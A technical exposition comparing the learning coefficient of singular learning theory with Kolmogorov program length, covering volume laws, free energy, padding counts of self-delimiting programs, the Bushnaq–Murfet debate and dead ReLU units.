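# Unused units, redundant parameters and program length in neural networks

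## Two measures of simplicity: the learning coefficient and program length

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the function fits a collection of examples. Most networks have more parameters than they need to compute the function they learn. Some parameters may have no effect on the output, and others may matter only in combination. Counting parameters therefore overstates how complex the network is. Two quite different measures of complexity, the learning coefficient and program length, adjust for the extra parameters.

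The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It measures how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the standard for a good setting gets stricter. Program length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes a given function. Anyone can append arbitrary bits to a program after the point where the machine stops reading, and these bits don't count toward its length. The two measures are connected by the question of whether the unused parts of a network likewise add nothing to its complexity.

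### A network and its excess loss

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, writes a network with one hidden layer and no biases as

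Y = A σ(B X) + noise,

where X is the list of inputs, the matrix B holds the weights coming into the hidden units, σ is the activation function, and the matrix A holds the weights going out. With N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs there are H(N + M) weights, so two inputs, three hidden units and one output make nine. This is the nominal parameter count. Write w for the whole list of parameters and d for how many there are. A setting of w is then a point in a d-dimensional region, the parameter space.

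A loss function scores how badly the network predicts. For numerical outputs the usual choice is squared error, which also has a probabilistic reading. As Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, spell out, if the data are the network's output plus Gaussian noise, then squared error is (up to scaling and an added constant) the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the data. Let Lₙ(w) be the average loss over n training examples, and let L(w) be the average over the distribution from which the examples come. The excess loss is

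K(w) = L(w) − (the smallest value of L).

K(w) is zero at the best parameters and positive everywhere else. When the network can compute the true function exactly and the noise has variance one, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true function. Aoyagi (2025) uses this form for layered networks in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*.

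In a model without redundancy, K(w) = 0 at a single point, but in a network the parameters where K(w) = 0 often form a curve, a surface or something larger. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. This is called degeneracy, a term that covers both directions along which the loss does not rise and directions along which it rises more slowly than the square of the distance moved.

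### The volume law

Allow a small tolerance ε and ask how much of parameter space has excess loss at most ε. Call this volume V(ε). It shrinks as ε does, and Watanabe found the form that the shrinking takes:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, and m is a positive integer called its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so a comparatively large share of parameter space does nearly as well as the best setting.

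*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same law inside a small ball around one minimum w\*, where the exponent is the local learning coefficient, λ(w\*). The global λ is the smallest local value over the set where K = 0, because the region whose volume shrinks most slowly eventually dominates the total.

One can also state the law in bits. Picking out a region of volume V in a space of volume one takes −log₂ V bits, or about λ log₂(1/ε) by the law. So Furman and Lau describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

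The law requires K to be analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near each point. ReLU networks need separate treatment because their activation function has a corner. Aoyagi divides the input space into regions according to which units are active.

### Three small cases

Take two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, so that parameter space is a square of area 4.

Suppose first that K = w₁² + w₂², which is small only when both parameters are near zero. The points with K ≤ ε fill a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε. The exponent of ε is 1 and there is no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

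Now let K = w₁². The second parameter is free, meaning it has no effect on the loss. The good points fill a strip around the line w₁ = 0, of width 2√ε and length 2, so V(ε) = 4√ε. This gives λ = ½ and m = 1. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compare the same two geometries in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by the number of bits each requires. By their formulas, a tolerance of 1/1024 requires about ten bits when both parameters matter and about five when one is free, give or take a constant.

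The third case, K = w₁²w₂², comes from a real but tiny network with one input x, one linear hidden unit, an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂. The target function is zero everywhere. The network's output is w₂w₁x, so K is w₁²w₂² times a constant that doesn't affect the exponent. K is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect parameters form a cross made up of the two coordinate axes.

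To find the area, put s = √ε and look at the quarter of the square where both weights are positive. The condition there is w₁w₂ ≤ s. For w₁ below s, every w₂ up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of s. For w₁ between s and 1, w₂ can go up to s/w₁, and integrating s/w₁ from s to 1 gives s log(1/s). Adding the two pieces and multiplying by four for the four quarters,

V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε).

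The second term wins as ε goes to zero, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

At the centre of this cross, K stays at zero along both axes and all its second derivatives vanish. The true exponent λ is still ½, because K rises along the diagonals, though only as a fourth power. Counting flat directions at that point would wrongly give λ = 0, as if neither parameter had any effect. On the arms, away from the centre, one direction is flat and the other is not, so the count gives the right exponent there, and the crossing contributes the logarithm.

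| Excess loss K | Nominal parameters | Used parameters | λ | 2λ | m | V at ε = 10⁻⁴ | V at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| w₁² | 2 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 1 on the arms, 0 by a flat-direction count at the centre | ½ | 1 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.032 |

The effect of the logarithm fades slowly. When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the area falls by a factor of 10 in the second case but only about 7 in the third. Fitting a pure power law to the two areas in the bottom row would give an exponent of about 0.43.

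If the target function for the same network is f(x) = x/2 instead of zero, K becomes a multiple of (w₁w₂ − ½)². The parameters that compute this function exactly form a hyperbola, a smooth curve with one direction along it and one across it, so λ is again ½ but m is 1. The zero function and x/2 therefore have the same learning coefficient in this network, and only the multiplicity distinguishes them, although the zero function is simpler by most measures.

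Areas are easy to compute in two dimensions. For larger problems, Lau and colleagues give Watanabe's general rule. If K can be written in some coordinates as a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × … × u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element then carries a factor u₁^(h₁) × … × u_d^(h_d), λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) and m is how many of them tie for smallest. If there are several coordinate patches, λ is the smallest value over all of them. For w₁²w₂², both k's are 1 and both h's are 0, so the rule gives ½ twice, hence λ = ½ and m = 2. The sum w₁² + w₂² is not a product, but the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The second factor is never zero, so it does not affect λ. The area element picks up a factor |u₁|, so h₁ = 1, k₁ = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that such substitutions exist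 for every analytic K, but finding them is hard for all but small networks, so few exact values of λ are known.

### Free energy and the cost of a parameter

The learning coefficient also has a statistical meaning, and this is where it begins to look like a length. A Bayesian starts with a prior density φ(w) over the parameters and weights each setting by how well it predicts the data. The total weight is the evidence,

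Zₙ = ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

and the free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. For n independent data points, Watanabe's free-energy formula is

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability,

where w₀ is any best parameter and the logarithms are natural. A rough argument shows where the middle terms come from. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is much larger. The integral therefore behaves like the volume V(1/n), which the volume law puts at about n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

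The proof also requires other hypotheses, including analyticity, a bounded parameter space and a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. Troiani and Murfet (2026) set these out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. Lau and colleagues note that the variance condition holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

With a million data points, log n is about 13.8. Ignoring the bounded remainder, the penalty for parameters is 13.8 in the first small case, 6.9 in the second, and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 in the third. Freeing one parameter lowers this penalty by 6.9 natural units, or about ten bits.

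These are literally code lengths. A code can always give data of probability p a description of length about −log p, so high evidence means a short description. Urdshals and colleagues prove a version in which a sender first transmits a choice of distribution from the model and then the data encoded with it. When the true distribution is in the model, some such code exceeds the best possible length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term. In the simplest case, a biased coin with one parameter, *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) puts the model's complexity at ½ log n, to within a constant. The factor of ½ arises because n tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so there is no use in stating it more precisely, and stating a number to that precision takes a description of length ½ log n.

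### Regular models and free parameters

Statisticians call a model regular when nothing in it is redundant. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) lists three conditions: K has a unique minimiser, the matrix of second derivatives of K is positive definite there, and the minimiser lies in the interior of the parameter space. Under these conditions, K is approximately a sum of d squares near its minimum, in suitable coordinates. The set K ≤ ε is then close to a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose axes have lengths proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1. How steeply K rises from its minimum affects the constant c but not the exponent.

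Suppose that K does not depend on k of the d parameters and is regular in the rest. The good set is then an ellipsoid in d − k dimensions multiplied by the full range of each free parameter. Its volume is proportional to ε^((d−k)/2), so λ = (d − k)/2. Freeing one more parameter removes a factor of √ε from the volume and lowers λ by ½, which is why 2λ is called the effective parameter count. This count equals d in a regular model, and Furman and Lau state that it is at most d in a singular one.

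The free direction can be a combination of the original parameters. If K = (w₁ + w₂)², changing either weight alone changes the loss, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not. Taking w₁ + w₂ as a new coordinate turns this into the strip again, with λ = ½. Lau and colleagues prove that this is valid, because a smooth and smoothly invertible change of variables leaves the learning coefficient unchanged. "Used parameters" therefore means independent directions that affect the loss, and a network can have fewer of these than weights even if changing any single weight changes the loss.

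Adding a new free parameter, unlike freeing an existing one, raises the nominal parameter count by one and leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged.

### Program length

The program length of a function f, written ℓ(f), is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal computer U, a machine that can run any program. (The usual symbol is K, which this report uses for excess loss.) *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) gives the standard definition for finite strings, in which programs are self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. This definition also covers functions with finitely many possible inputs, since the table of outputs is a string. Self-delimiting programs can be padded because the machine doesn't read what follows them on the tape, so at a fixed total length, a shorter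 program leaves more bits free.

Few strings have short programs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that at most 2^k strings can have a program length of k, because there are only 2^k possible programs of k bits. Summing this bound over shorter program lengths shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, so a function with a short program is an exception.

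Program length depends on the machine, but only up to a constant. In Troiani and Murfet's formulation, a universal machine U imitates any other machine T after reading a fixed code for T. If p is the shortest program for f on T, then the code for T followed by p computes f on U. The length on U therefore exceeds the length on T by at most the length of that code. If T is also universal, the same argument applies with U and T swapped, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant that is the same for every f. For example, the size of a Python interpreter written in C does not depend on the Python program it runs. For a small function, the constant can exceed the program length, so the program length of a single small function means little unless the machine is specified.

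### Used parts

Adding a padding bit to a string leaves ℓ(f) unchanged, just as adding a fully free parameter to a network leaves 2λ unchanged. But program length is a fixed number of bits, while λ is the rate at which the description length of the parameters grows with log n, where n is the number of data points. That length is λ log n, or 2λ × ½ log n, which corresponds to 2λ used parameters, each stated to the precision the data can support. So 2λ resembles a number of memory cells that get larger as data accumulate.

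Troiani and Murfet connect the two measures by a theorem. The Solomonoff distribution gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and gives each string the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string. Troiani and Murfet build a single machine that uses random input bits to specify a parameter with increasing precision, sampling data from the model as it does so. The probability that this machine produces a given data set agrees with the Bayesian evidence to within a factor of about 5, however large the data set. The Solomonoff code length of the data is therefore at most n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. This relates the learning coefficient λ to program length, but it does not show that 2λ is itself the length of a program or description, because the result is only an upper bound, it concerns descriptions of the data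 rather than the function, and the bounded term includes the length of the network architecture's description.

Nor could it in general, as an example from Lau and colleagues makes plain. They take a very simple function f₁, such as the identity, and a very complicated one f₂, such as a random lookup table, and mix them with a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

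The model computes f₁, the identity, at w = 1. Near that point the excess loss grows as the square of the distance, so λ = ½. It computes f₂, the lookup table, at w = 0, where the excess loss grows as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. With the loss scaled so that the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, and at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, about 56 per cent of the parameter range counts as computing the lookup table and about 0.13 per cent as computing the identity. The lookup table therefore has a much smaller learning coefficient, although it is the more complicated function. Exchanging f₁ and f₂ in the formula swaps the coefficients, so the complexity term for the same function is ½ log n in one model and (1/16) log n in the other. That gap grows with n, whereas changing the universal machine changes program length by at most a constant.

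Lau and colleagues conclude that the learning coefficient measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement, not how complex the task is. Furman and Lau use the same example but say it feels contrived, because the parameter w only blends two algorithms that someone chose beforehand. The weights of a network determine what the algorithm is, which makes them closer to source code than to a tuning knob. Furman and Lau think the coefficient may be independent of the model in some way for neural networks, but they propose this as a research direction, not a result.

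If weights are like source code, an unused weight should be like padding. We can check this by calculating, for each way a weight can go unused, whether 2λ measures the length of the used part of the network the way program length measures the used part of a padded string.

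## How many padded programs compute the same function

The unread bits that pad a program don't count toward its length, but each way of filling them gives another string that computes the same function. At a fixed total length, a function with a short program therefore has far more such strings than a function with a long one, so a random string is far more likely to compute the function with the short program.

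### The count

Fix a total length of T bits, and let f be a function whose shortest program has ℓ bits, with ℓ no larger than T. Put that program at the start of the string. The machine reads it and never reads the remaining T − ℓ bits, so each of those can be 0 or 1. This gives 2^(T−ℓ) strings that compute f. There are 2^T strings altogether, so tossing a fair coin T times produces a string for f with probability at least

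2^(T−ℓ) / 2^T = 2^(−ℓ).

When T = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible strings. A function that has a 5-bit program leaves 15 bits free, and one that needs 12 bits leaves 8.

| Total length T | Strings for the 5-bit program | Strings for the 12-bit program | Share, 5-bit | Share, 12-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 128 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/4,096 |
| 20 | 32,768 | 256 | 1/32 | 1/4,096 |
| 30 | 33,554,432 | 262,144 | 1/32 | 1/4,096 |

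The function with the shorter program is 128 times as likely at every T, because its program is seven bits shorter and 2⁷ = 128. Increasing T from 20 bits to 30 multiplies both functions' counts and the total number of programs by 1,024, so the extra padding doesn't change either function's probability.

The shares are lower bounds, since a function can have several programs. If some 9-bit program that doesn't begin with the 5-bit one also computes the first function, it contributes another 2,048 strings at T = 20 and raises the share from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. For self-delimiting programs, though, a function with no short program can't make up the difference by having many long ones. Levin's coding theorem shows that the total share of all programs for f is at most a constant times 2^(−ℓ), with the same constant for every f. The idea is that only a few functions can have large shares, so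 a short program can specify any of them by its position in a list. A function's share therefore determines its program length to within a fixed number of bits.

### Where the program ends

The count assumes that programs are self-delimiting. For example, a machine might have three programs, 0, 10 and 11. It reads one bit at a time and stops after the first bit if that bit is 0. Of the eight three-bit strings, four begin with 0, two with 10 and two with 11, so each string begins with exactly one program. The machine is called prefix-free because no program is the beginning of another.

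A plain machine receives a string with its end marked. It can therefore treat 0, 00 and 001 as three unrelated programs, in which case adding bits to 0 changes what the machine does. At the extreme, a machine that prints its input gives a different output for each of the 2^T strings of length T, and none is a padded copy of another program.

A plain program becomes self-delimiting if its length is written in front of it. One simple way is to write the length in binary with every digit doubled, then add 01 as an end marker. The length 5 is 101 in binary, so the header is 11001101 and a 5-bit program grows to 13 bits. A 12-bit program grows to 22 bits and no longer fits in a 20-bit string. For a program of a million bits, the header is only 42 bits long. The choice between plain and self-delimiting machines therefore matters a good deal for toy examples but very little for long programs.

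Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses a machine that he calls plain, and he warns readers that many textbook results assume a prefix-free one. His machine does, however, read its program from a tape that moves in one direction only. A program that does all its work without calling for the next bit leaves the rest of the tape free, whether or not it ever halts. A later wording of *From SLT to AIT* gives the count explicitly: append arbitrary "garbage bits" to the shortest program until it has length T, and there are at least 2^(T−ℓ) results. (Code that the machine would run on other inputs is not padding in this sense, even if the given inputs never reach it.)

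The Solomonoff distribution favours short programs by assigning them larger weights. When programs are padded to equal length, no such weighting is needed. Every padded string has the same probability, 2^(−T), and shorter programs have a higher total probability because they have more padded copies.

### From a count to an error bound

Bushnaq uses the count to bound how many errors a Bayesian learner can make. The learner receives inputs one at a time and predicts the probability that each input's label is 1 before seeing the label. An unknown program μ, which may involve chance, generates the labels. The learner treats every T-bit string as a program that outputs this probability, and starts by giving each string the weight 2^(−T). After seeing each label, it multiplies each string's weight by the probability that string gave to the label, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It predicts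 the weighted average of the strings' probabilities.

The proof needs only one inequality. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence of N labels is the sum, over all strings, of 2^(−T) times the probability that the string gives to the sequence. Throw away every term except the padded copies of μ. There are at least 2^(T−ℓ(μ)) of these, so the learner's probability is at least 2^(−ℓ(μ)) times the probability under μ itself. Taking minus the logarithm to base 2 turns this into a statement about loss in bits:

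expected total loss of the learner ≤ ℓ(μ) + expected total loss of μ.

If μ has 12 bits, the learner loses at most 12 bits more than μ does, however many labels it predicts. If μ is also deterministic, its own loss is zero. Each time the learner gives the wrong label a higher probability than the right one, the right one has a probability of at most a half, so the learner loses at least one bit. It can therefore make at most 12 such mistakes. The argument holds wherever the inputs come from, whereas Watanabe's free-energy formula, in the form given earlier, assumes independent draws from one distribution.

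This learner is not computable, because some programs never finish. Bushnaq next restricts the machine to a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of steps. The true μ may not run within these limits, but the same proof works for any program μ\* that does, and the learner's total loss is at most ℓ(μ\*) plus the total loss of μ\*. Moving to another machine adds the length of a simulator, as it does for ordinary program length. It also increases memory by a constant factor and the number of steps from t to on the order of t log t.

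### Volume in place of the count

For a network, the learner starts with a uniform prior over a cube of parameter settings. A single setting w\* has no volume, so the proof needs a tolerance. Bushnaq collects all the settings whose log-probabilities, measured in bits, differ from those of w\* by at most ε on every possible input and label. Let C(w\*, ε) be minus log₂ of the share of the cube that these settings fill. Throwing away everything outside this set gives

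expected total loss of the learner ≤ C(w\*, ε) + Nε + expected total loss of w\*.

The share of volume replaces 2^(−ℓ), and C(w\*, ε) replaces program length. The extra term Nε accounts for the fact that a setting in the set can do worse than w\* by up to ε bits on each label.

Suppose that k of the parameters must each lie in a window 1/64 as wide as their range, and that the others can take any value. The share is then 64^(−k), and C is 6k bits. With k = 3, C is 18 bits whether the network has three parameters or a thousand, because a free parameter, like a padding bit, adds nothing to C. Halving the windows adds one bit for each constrained parameter, which raises C to 21 bits.

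C(w\*, ε) resembles −log₂ V(ε), where V(ε) is the volume behind the learning coefficient, but V(ε) depends on the average loss over the training distribution and C depends on the worst case over all inputs. A hidden unit that stays silent on every training input but would respond to others can be free for V(ε) and not for C. At the same tolerance, C should therefore be at least as large. (The first version of Bushnaq's post had this the wrong way round; the current text of *From SLT to AIT* has it right.)

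Bushnaq leaves open whether C grows like −λ′ log₂ ε for some new coefficient λ′. In a regular model whose probabilities stay away from zero, it does, and λ′ is k, the number of used parameters, whereas λ is k/2. The coefficients differ because a log-probability changes in proportion to a change in a parameter, while the average excess loss changes as the square. A tolerance of ε on log-probabilities therefore confines each used parameter to a window proportional to ε, compared with √ε for V(ε). With ε set to about 1/N, the penalty in Bushnaq's bound is about k log₂ N bits, twice the penalty in Watanabe's formula. The bound is loose, but free parameters still add nothing to it.

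Neither version describes how people actually train networks. Bushnaq had made the counting argument informally in an earlier conversation, which Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry published under their first names as *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. Dmitry objected there that gradient descent doesn't sample from the prior, and that what it can find matters more than what has the largest volume. The standard example is parity, where the label depends on whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A short program computes it, and linear algebra recovers the subset easily, but a network trained on examples struggles. Bushnaq agreed, and called his slides a simplified first story. The count measures how much room a function takes up, which the learning coefficient also concerns, but a function with a large share can still be hard for training to reach.

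### A constant number of bits and a coefficient of log n

In the error bound, program length is a fixed number of bits, while the penalty λ log n grows with the number of data points n. The table gives the leading penalty in bits for the two programs above and for two regular networks, one with two used parameters and one with four.

| Data points n | 5-bit program | 12-bit program | λ = 1 (two used parameters) | λ = 2 (four used parameters) |
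|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 10⁶ | 5 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| 10⁹ | 5 | 12 | 30 | 60 |

The gap between the programs stays at seven bits, so the prior odds between them are 128 to 1 however much data arrives. For the networks, the ratio of the two volumes at tolerance 1/n is about n to 1, up to a constant. Each used parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits, which is about five bits at a thousand data points and fifteen at a billion. So a λ of 2 can be compared with 12 bits only after n or a precision is fixed.

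Daniel Murfet raised an objection centred on this mismatch in the comments on *Proof idea*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch of the programme. *Proof idea* proposed that Bayesian learning on a recurrent network, or on a transformer that feeds its outputs back in as inputs, amounts to Solomonoff induction (Bayesian learning over programs) with limits on length, time and memory. It also described λ in such networks as "sort of" program length.

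Murfet separated two steps that are easy to run together. If a learner has a countable list of hypotheses and gives the true one a prior weight w, its total excess loss is at most log(1/w). This is a general fact about Bayesian learning and holds for any prior. Program length appears only when someone chooses w to be 2^(−ℓ). For a continuous family of hypotheses with d parameters and no redundancy, the corresponding bound is

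log(1/w) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + a term that does not grow with n,

where w is now a prior density. Even if one ties that density to program length, it affects only a constant. With four parameters and a density of 2^(−12), the first term is 12 bits at any n. The second is about 35 bits at a million data points and 54 at a billion. In a singular model λ takes the place of d/2, and λ itself depends on the function that generates the data. Murfet saw no reason to care mainly about the smaller, constant term, and he thought program length looks central in Solomonoff induction only because the list of programs is countable.

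He then argued to Bushnaq that the connection doesn't follow just from regarding the weights as code. If the weights have finite precision, the hypotheses are countable, the first bound applies, and there is no learning coefficient. If the weights are continuous, the ordinary theory of λ applies and program length has no special role.

Bushnaq replied that nobody needs to choose a prior based on program length, since a uniform prior over the weights already contains one. A few layers of the transformer can simulate a universal machine and the other layers can store the program that it runs. A shorter program needs less storage, which frees weights, and the padding count then favours it exponentially. With b bits per parameter and layers that pass on lists of r numbers, his construction gave a bound (in bits) of roughly

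b × (parameters for the simulator) + b × (9/2 + 5r/2) × ℓ(μ).

The factor in the second term, (9/2 + 5r/2), is very large. With r = 100, it is 254.5 parameters per bit of program, or about 2,000 bits at eight bits per parameter. Bushnaq called the construction stupidly inefficient and hoped to reduce the factor to 1, though he had no proof that this was possible.

When Murfet asked where n was in this bound, Bushnaq answered that it doesn't appear as long as the precision is finite. For unlimited precision, he expected ½ log n to replace b, so that program length would appear where the free-energy formula has λ. This answers the complaint about the constant term, because the length then multiplies log n. In the best case, with one parameter per bit of program, 2λ would be at most ℓ(μ) plus the number of parameters in the simulator. This is still only an upper bound, because a network may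 have a way to compute the function with a lower λ than running a program on a simulated machine, and λ can fall below the number of bits in use if the network corrects errors in them. Murfet concluded that the relation is an inequality, with λ below program length, and that "sort of" was misleading, which Bushnaq conceded.

Murfet did believe in a relation of this weaker kind, and pointed to a theorem he had proved with Clift and Wallbridge in 2021. They place the codes of Turing machines inside a continuous space of noisy codes. Unused bits of a code then become degenerate directions, and the code's length limits the local learning coefficient at that point in the space.

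He also converted the coefficient λ into a length in bits, using the fact that each halving of an already small excess loss takes about λ bits. For λ = 2, going from 2^(−10) to 2^(−30) takes twenty halvings and so about 40 bits, on top of the description of the starting point. Limited precision stops this process. By the leading term alone, a used parameter needs eight bits at n = 65,536, and if it has only eight bits, that number can't keep growing with more data. Murfet accepted that with enough data the learner can tell neighbouring floating-point numbers apart. With far less data than that, he thought the continuous description was no more controversial than using differential equations for sound waves in a solid.

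The exchange is more useful for understanding the problem than the sketch is for solving it. In December 2025 Bushnaq added a note to *Proof idea* saying that it "contains many mistakes" and that the newer post supersedes it. The newer post drops the claim of equivalence and states two conjectures.

### Translating between machines and networks

Both conjectures take the way one universal machine simulates another as their model, with a network in the place of one of the machines.

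The first conjecture is that a learner that uses programs predicts about as well as any given network. The learner's total loss would be at most the sum of C(w\*, ε), the length of a program that describes the network's architecture, the network's loss, and some rounding terms. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

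The second conjecture goes in the opposite direction. A learner that uses a network would predict about as well as any given program μ\*, with a total loss of at most the sum of ℓ(μ\*), a term for specifying the simulated machine in the network's weights, the program's own loss, and Nε. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable real parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like one over programs. The conjecture might still hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine with limited memory and time, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. He first thought this ability would be enough, but when he tried to prove it for transformers, he kept getting a factor greater than 1 in front of ℓ(μ\*).

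If a factor of that kind were 2, the guaranteed share of a function would fall from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), ignoring the simulator's fixed overhead. The 5-bit program would have a guaranteed share of 1 in 1,024 and the 12-bit program about 1 in 17 million. The shorter program's guaranteed share would then be 16,384 times as large as the longer one's, compared with 128 times under the padding count. Shorter programs would still have the advantage, but the network would no longer be just another machine with a constant overhead.

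Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gets closer to an equality by changing the prior. Musat proves that, at any fixed precision, the smallest weight norm of a looped network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly) that outputs a given binary string equals the string's program length up to a logarithmic factor. At fixed precision, every weight norm equals the number of non-zero parameters up to constants. The corresponding prior comes from weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and favours setting unused weights to zero. The proof therefore differs from Bushnaq's, because an unused weight set to zero adds no penalty, whereas under a uniform prior it lowers the function's probability unless the function stays the same whatever value the weight takes.

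Bushnaq's storage scheme does not meet this requirement. In the comments on his post, he describes storing each bit of the program in one ReLU neuron. When the program is short, some neurons are left over, and a very negative bias keeps them from firing. Their other weights can take almost any value, as long as they don't grow large enough to overcome the bias. But he says the factor would fall to 1 only if the weights and biases of a leftover neuron were completely free, and the bias is not free because it has to keep the neuron off.

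## Dead ReLU units

To keep Bushnaq's leftover neurons off, the weights and the bias only have to satisfy an inequality. The size of the region where they satisfy it does not depend on the tolerance ε, so the condition changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent.

In a network with N inputs, one hidden layer and M outputs, a hidden ReLU unit computes max(0, b·x + c), where b is the vector of its N incoming weights and c is its bias. Suppose that every input x has length at most R and satisfies b·x + c ≤ −δ for some δ > 0. Changing b by a vector of length r and c by s moves b·x + c by at most Rr + |s|, so the unit still outputs zero on every input as long as Rr + |s| < δ. The M outgoing weights only multiply this zero, so they can take any value without changing the network's output. Near this setting, N + M + 1 parameters therefore have no effect on the excess loss K.

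Free parameters only multiply the volume of good settings by a constant, so the local learning coefficient λ and the multiplicity m are the same as if the unit were deleted.

This argument uses only volumes, so it does not require the network to be analytic, which ReLU networks are not. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls it strictly incorrect to speak of the learning coefficient of a ReLU network for this reason. For a ReLU network, λ here means the exponent of the volume, wherever the volume follows a power law.

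λ does not include the constant number of bits needed to keep a unit off, which can be large. With one input between −1 and 1, and a weight b and bias c drawn uniformly from the same range, the unit is dead when c ≤ −|b|. This has probability 1/4, so keeping the unit off takes two bits, however much data there is. With ten such inputs it takes about 26 bits. Units in later layers take fewer bits to keep off. Their inputs come from a ReLU layer and are never negative, so negative weights and a negative bias are enough. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, use this to show that a later unit with ten incoming weights, drawn with its bias from a distribution symmetric about zero, is dead with probability at least 1/2,048, so keeping it off takes at most 11 bits. Padding adds no bits, so a dead unit matches it exactly in λ but only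 approximately in total bits.

### Aoyagi's removal rule

Aoyagi turns the argument into a rule for deleting units. A hidden unit can be deleted, along with its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, if its output is zero on every input, both at the weights in question and at all nearby values of the weights and biases in its own layer and earlier layers.

Her example has two inputs, neither of them ever negative, two hidden units and one output without a bias:

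y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1).

The sum inside the second unit is never above −1, and the unit stays off as long as its two weights and its bias are negative, however large the inputs are. The network has eight parameters: four incoming weights, two biases and two outgoing weights. Four of them belong to the dead unit. The other four belong to the live unit, which contributes

a · max(0, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + c).

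Multiplying b₁, b₂ and c by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves this function unchanged. Only the products ab₁, ab₂ and ac matter, so the network uses three parameters.

This count gives λ = 3/2 only if K grows quadratically in all three products. Where the live unit is on, its output is ab₁x₁ + ab₂x₂ + ac, and inputs spread over any area on that side determine all three coefficients. A small change in the weights also moves the hinge, the line where the unit switches on. If the hinge moves by a distance η, the output changes by an amount of order η in a strip about η wide. This adds a term of order η³ to K, which is negligible next to the quadratic terms. So λ = 3/2 and m = 1. Aoyagi's general formula gives the same λ, (−1 + 1 + 3)/2, for one live unit, one output and three incoming parameters.

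Inputs on the off side of the hinge are not needed here, but they would matter if the output had a bias d. Inputs on the active side would still determine just three numbers, because d and ac appear there only as a sum. Inputs on the off side would determine d by itself, which would raise the count to four and λ to 2.

With a million data points, the penalty λ log n is 20.7 natural units for Aoyagi's network and 55.3 for a regular model with eight parameters.

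Multiplying a live hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's function unchanged. Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension of a parameter setting as the number of independent ways small changes to the parameters can alter the function. They prove that it is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A dead unit lowers it further, because the function's derivatives with respect to all of that unit's parameters are zero.

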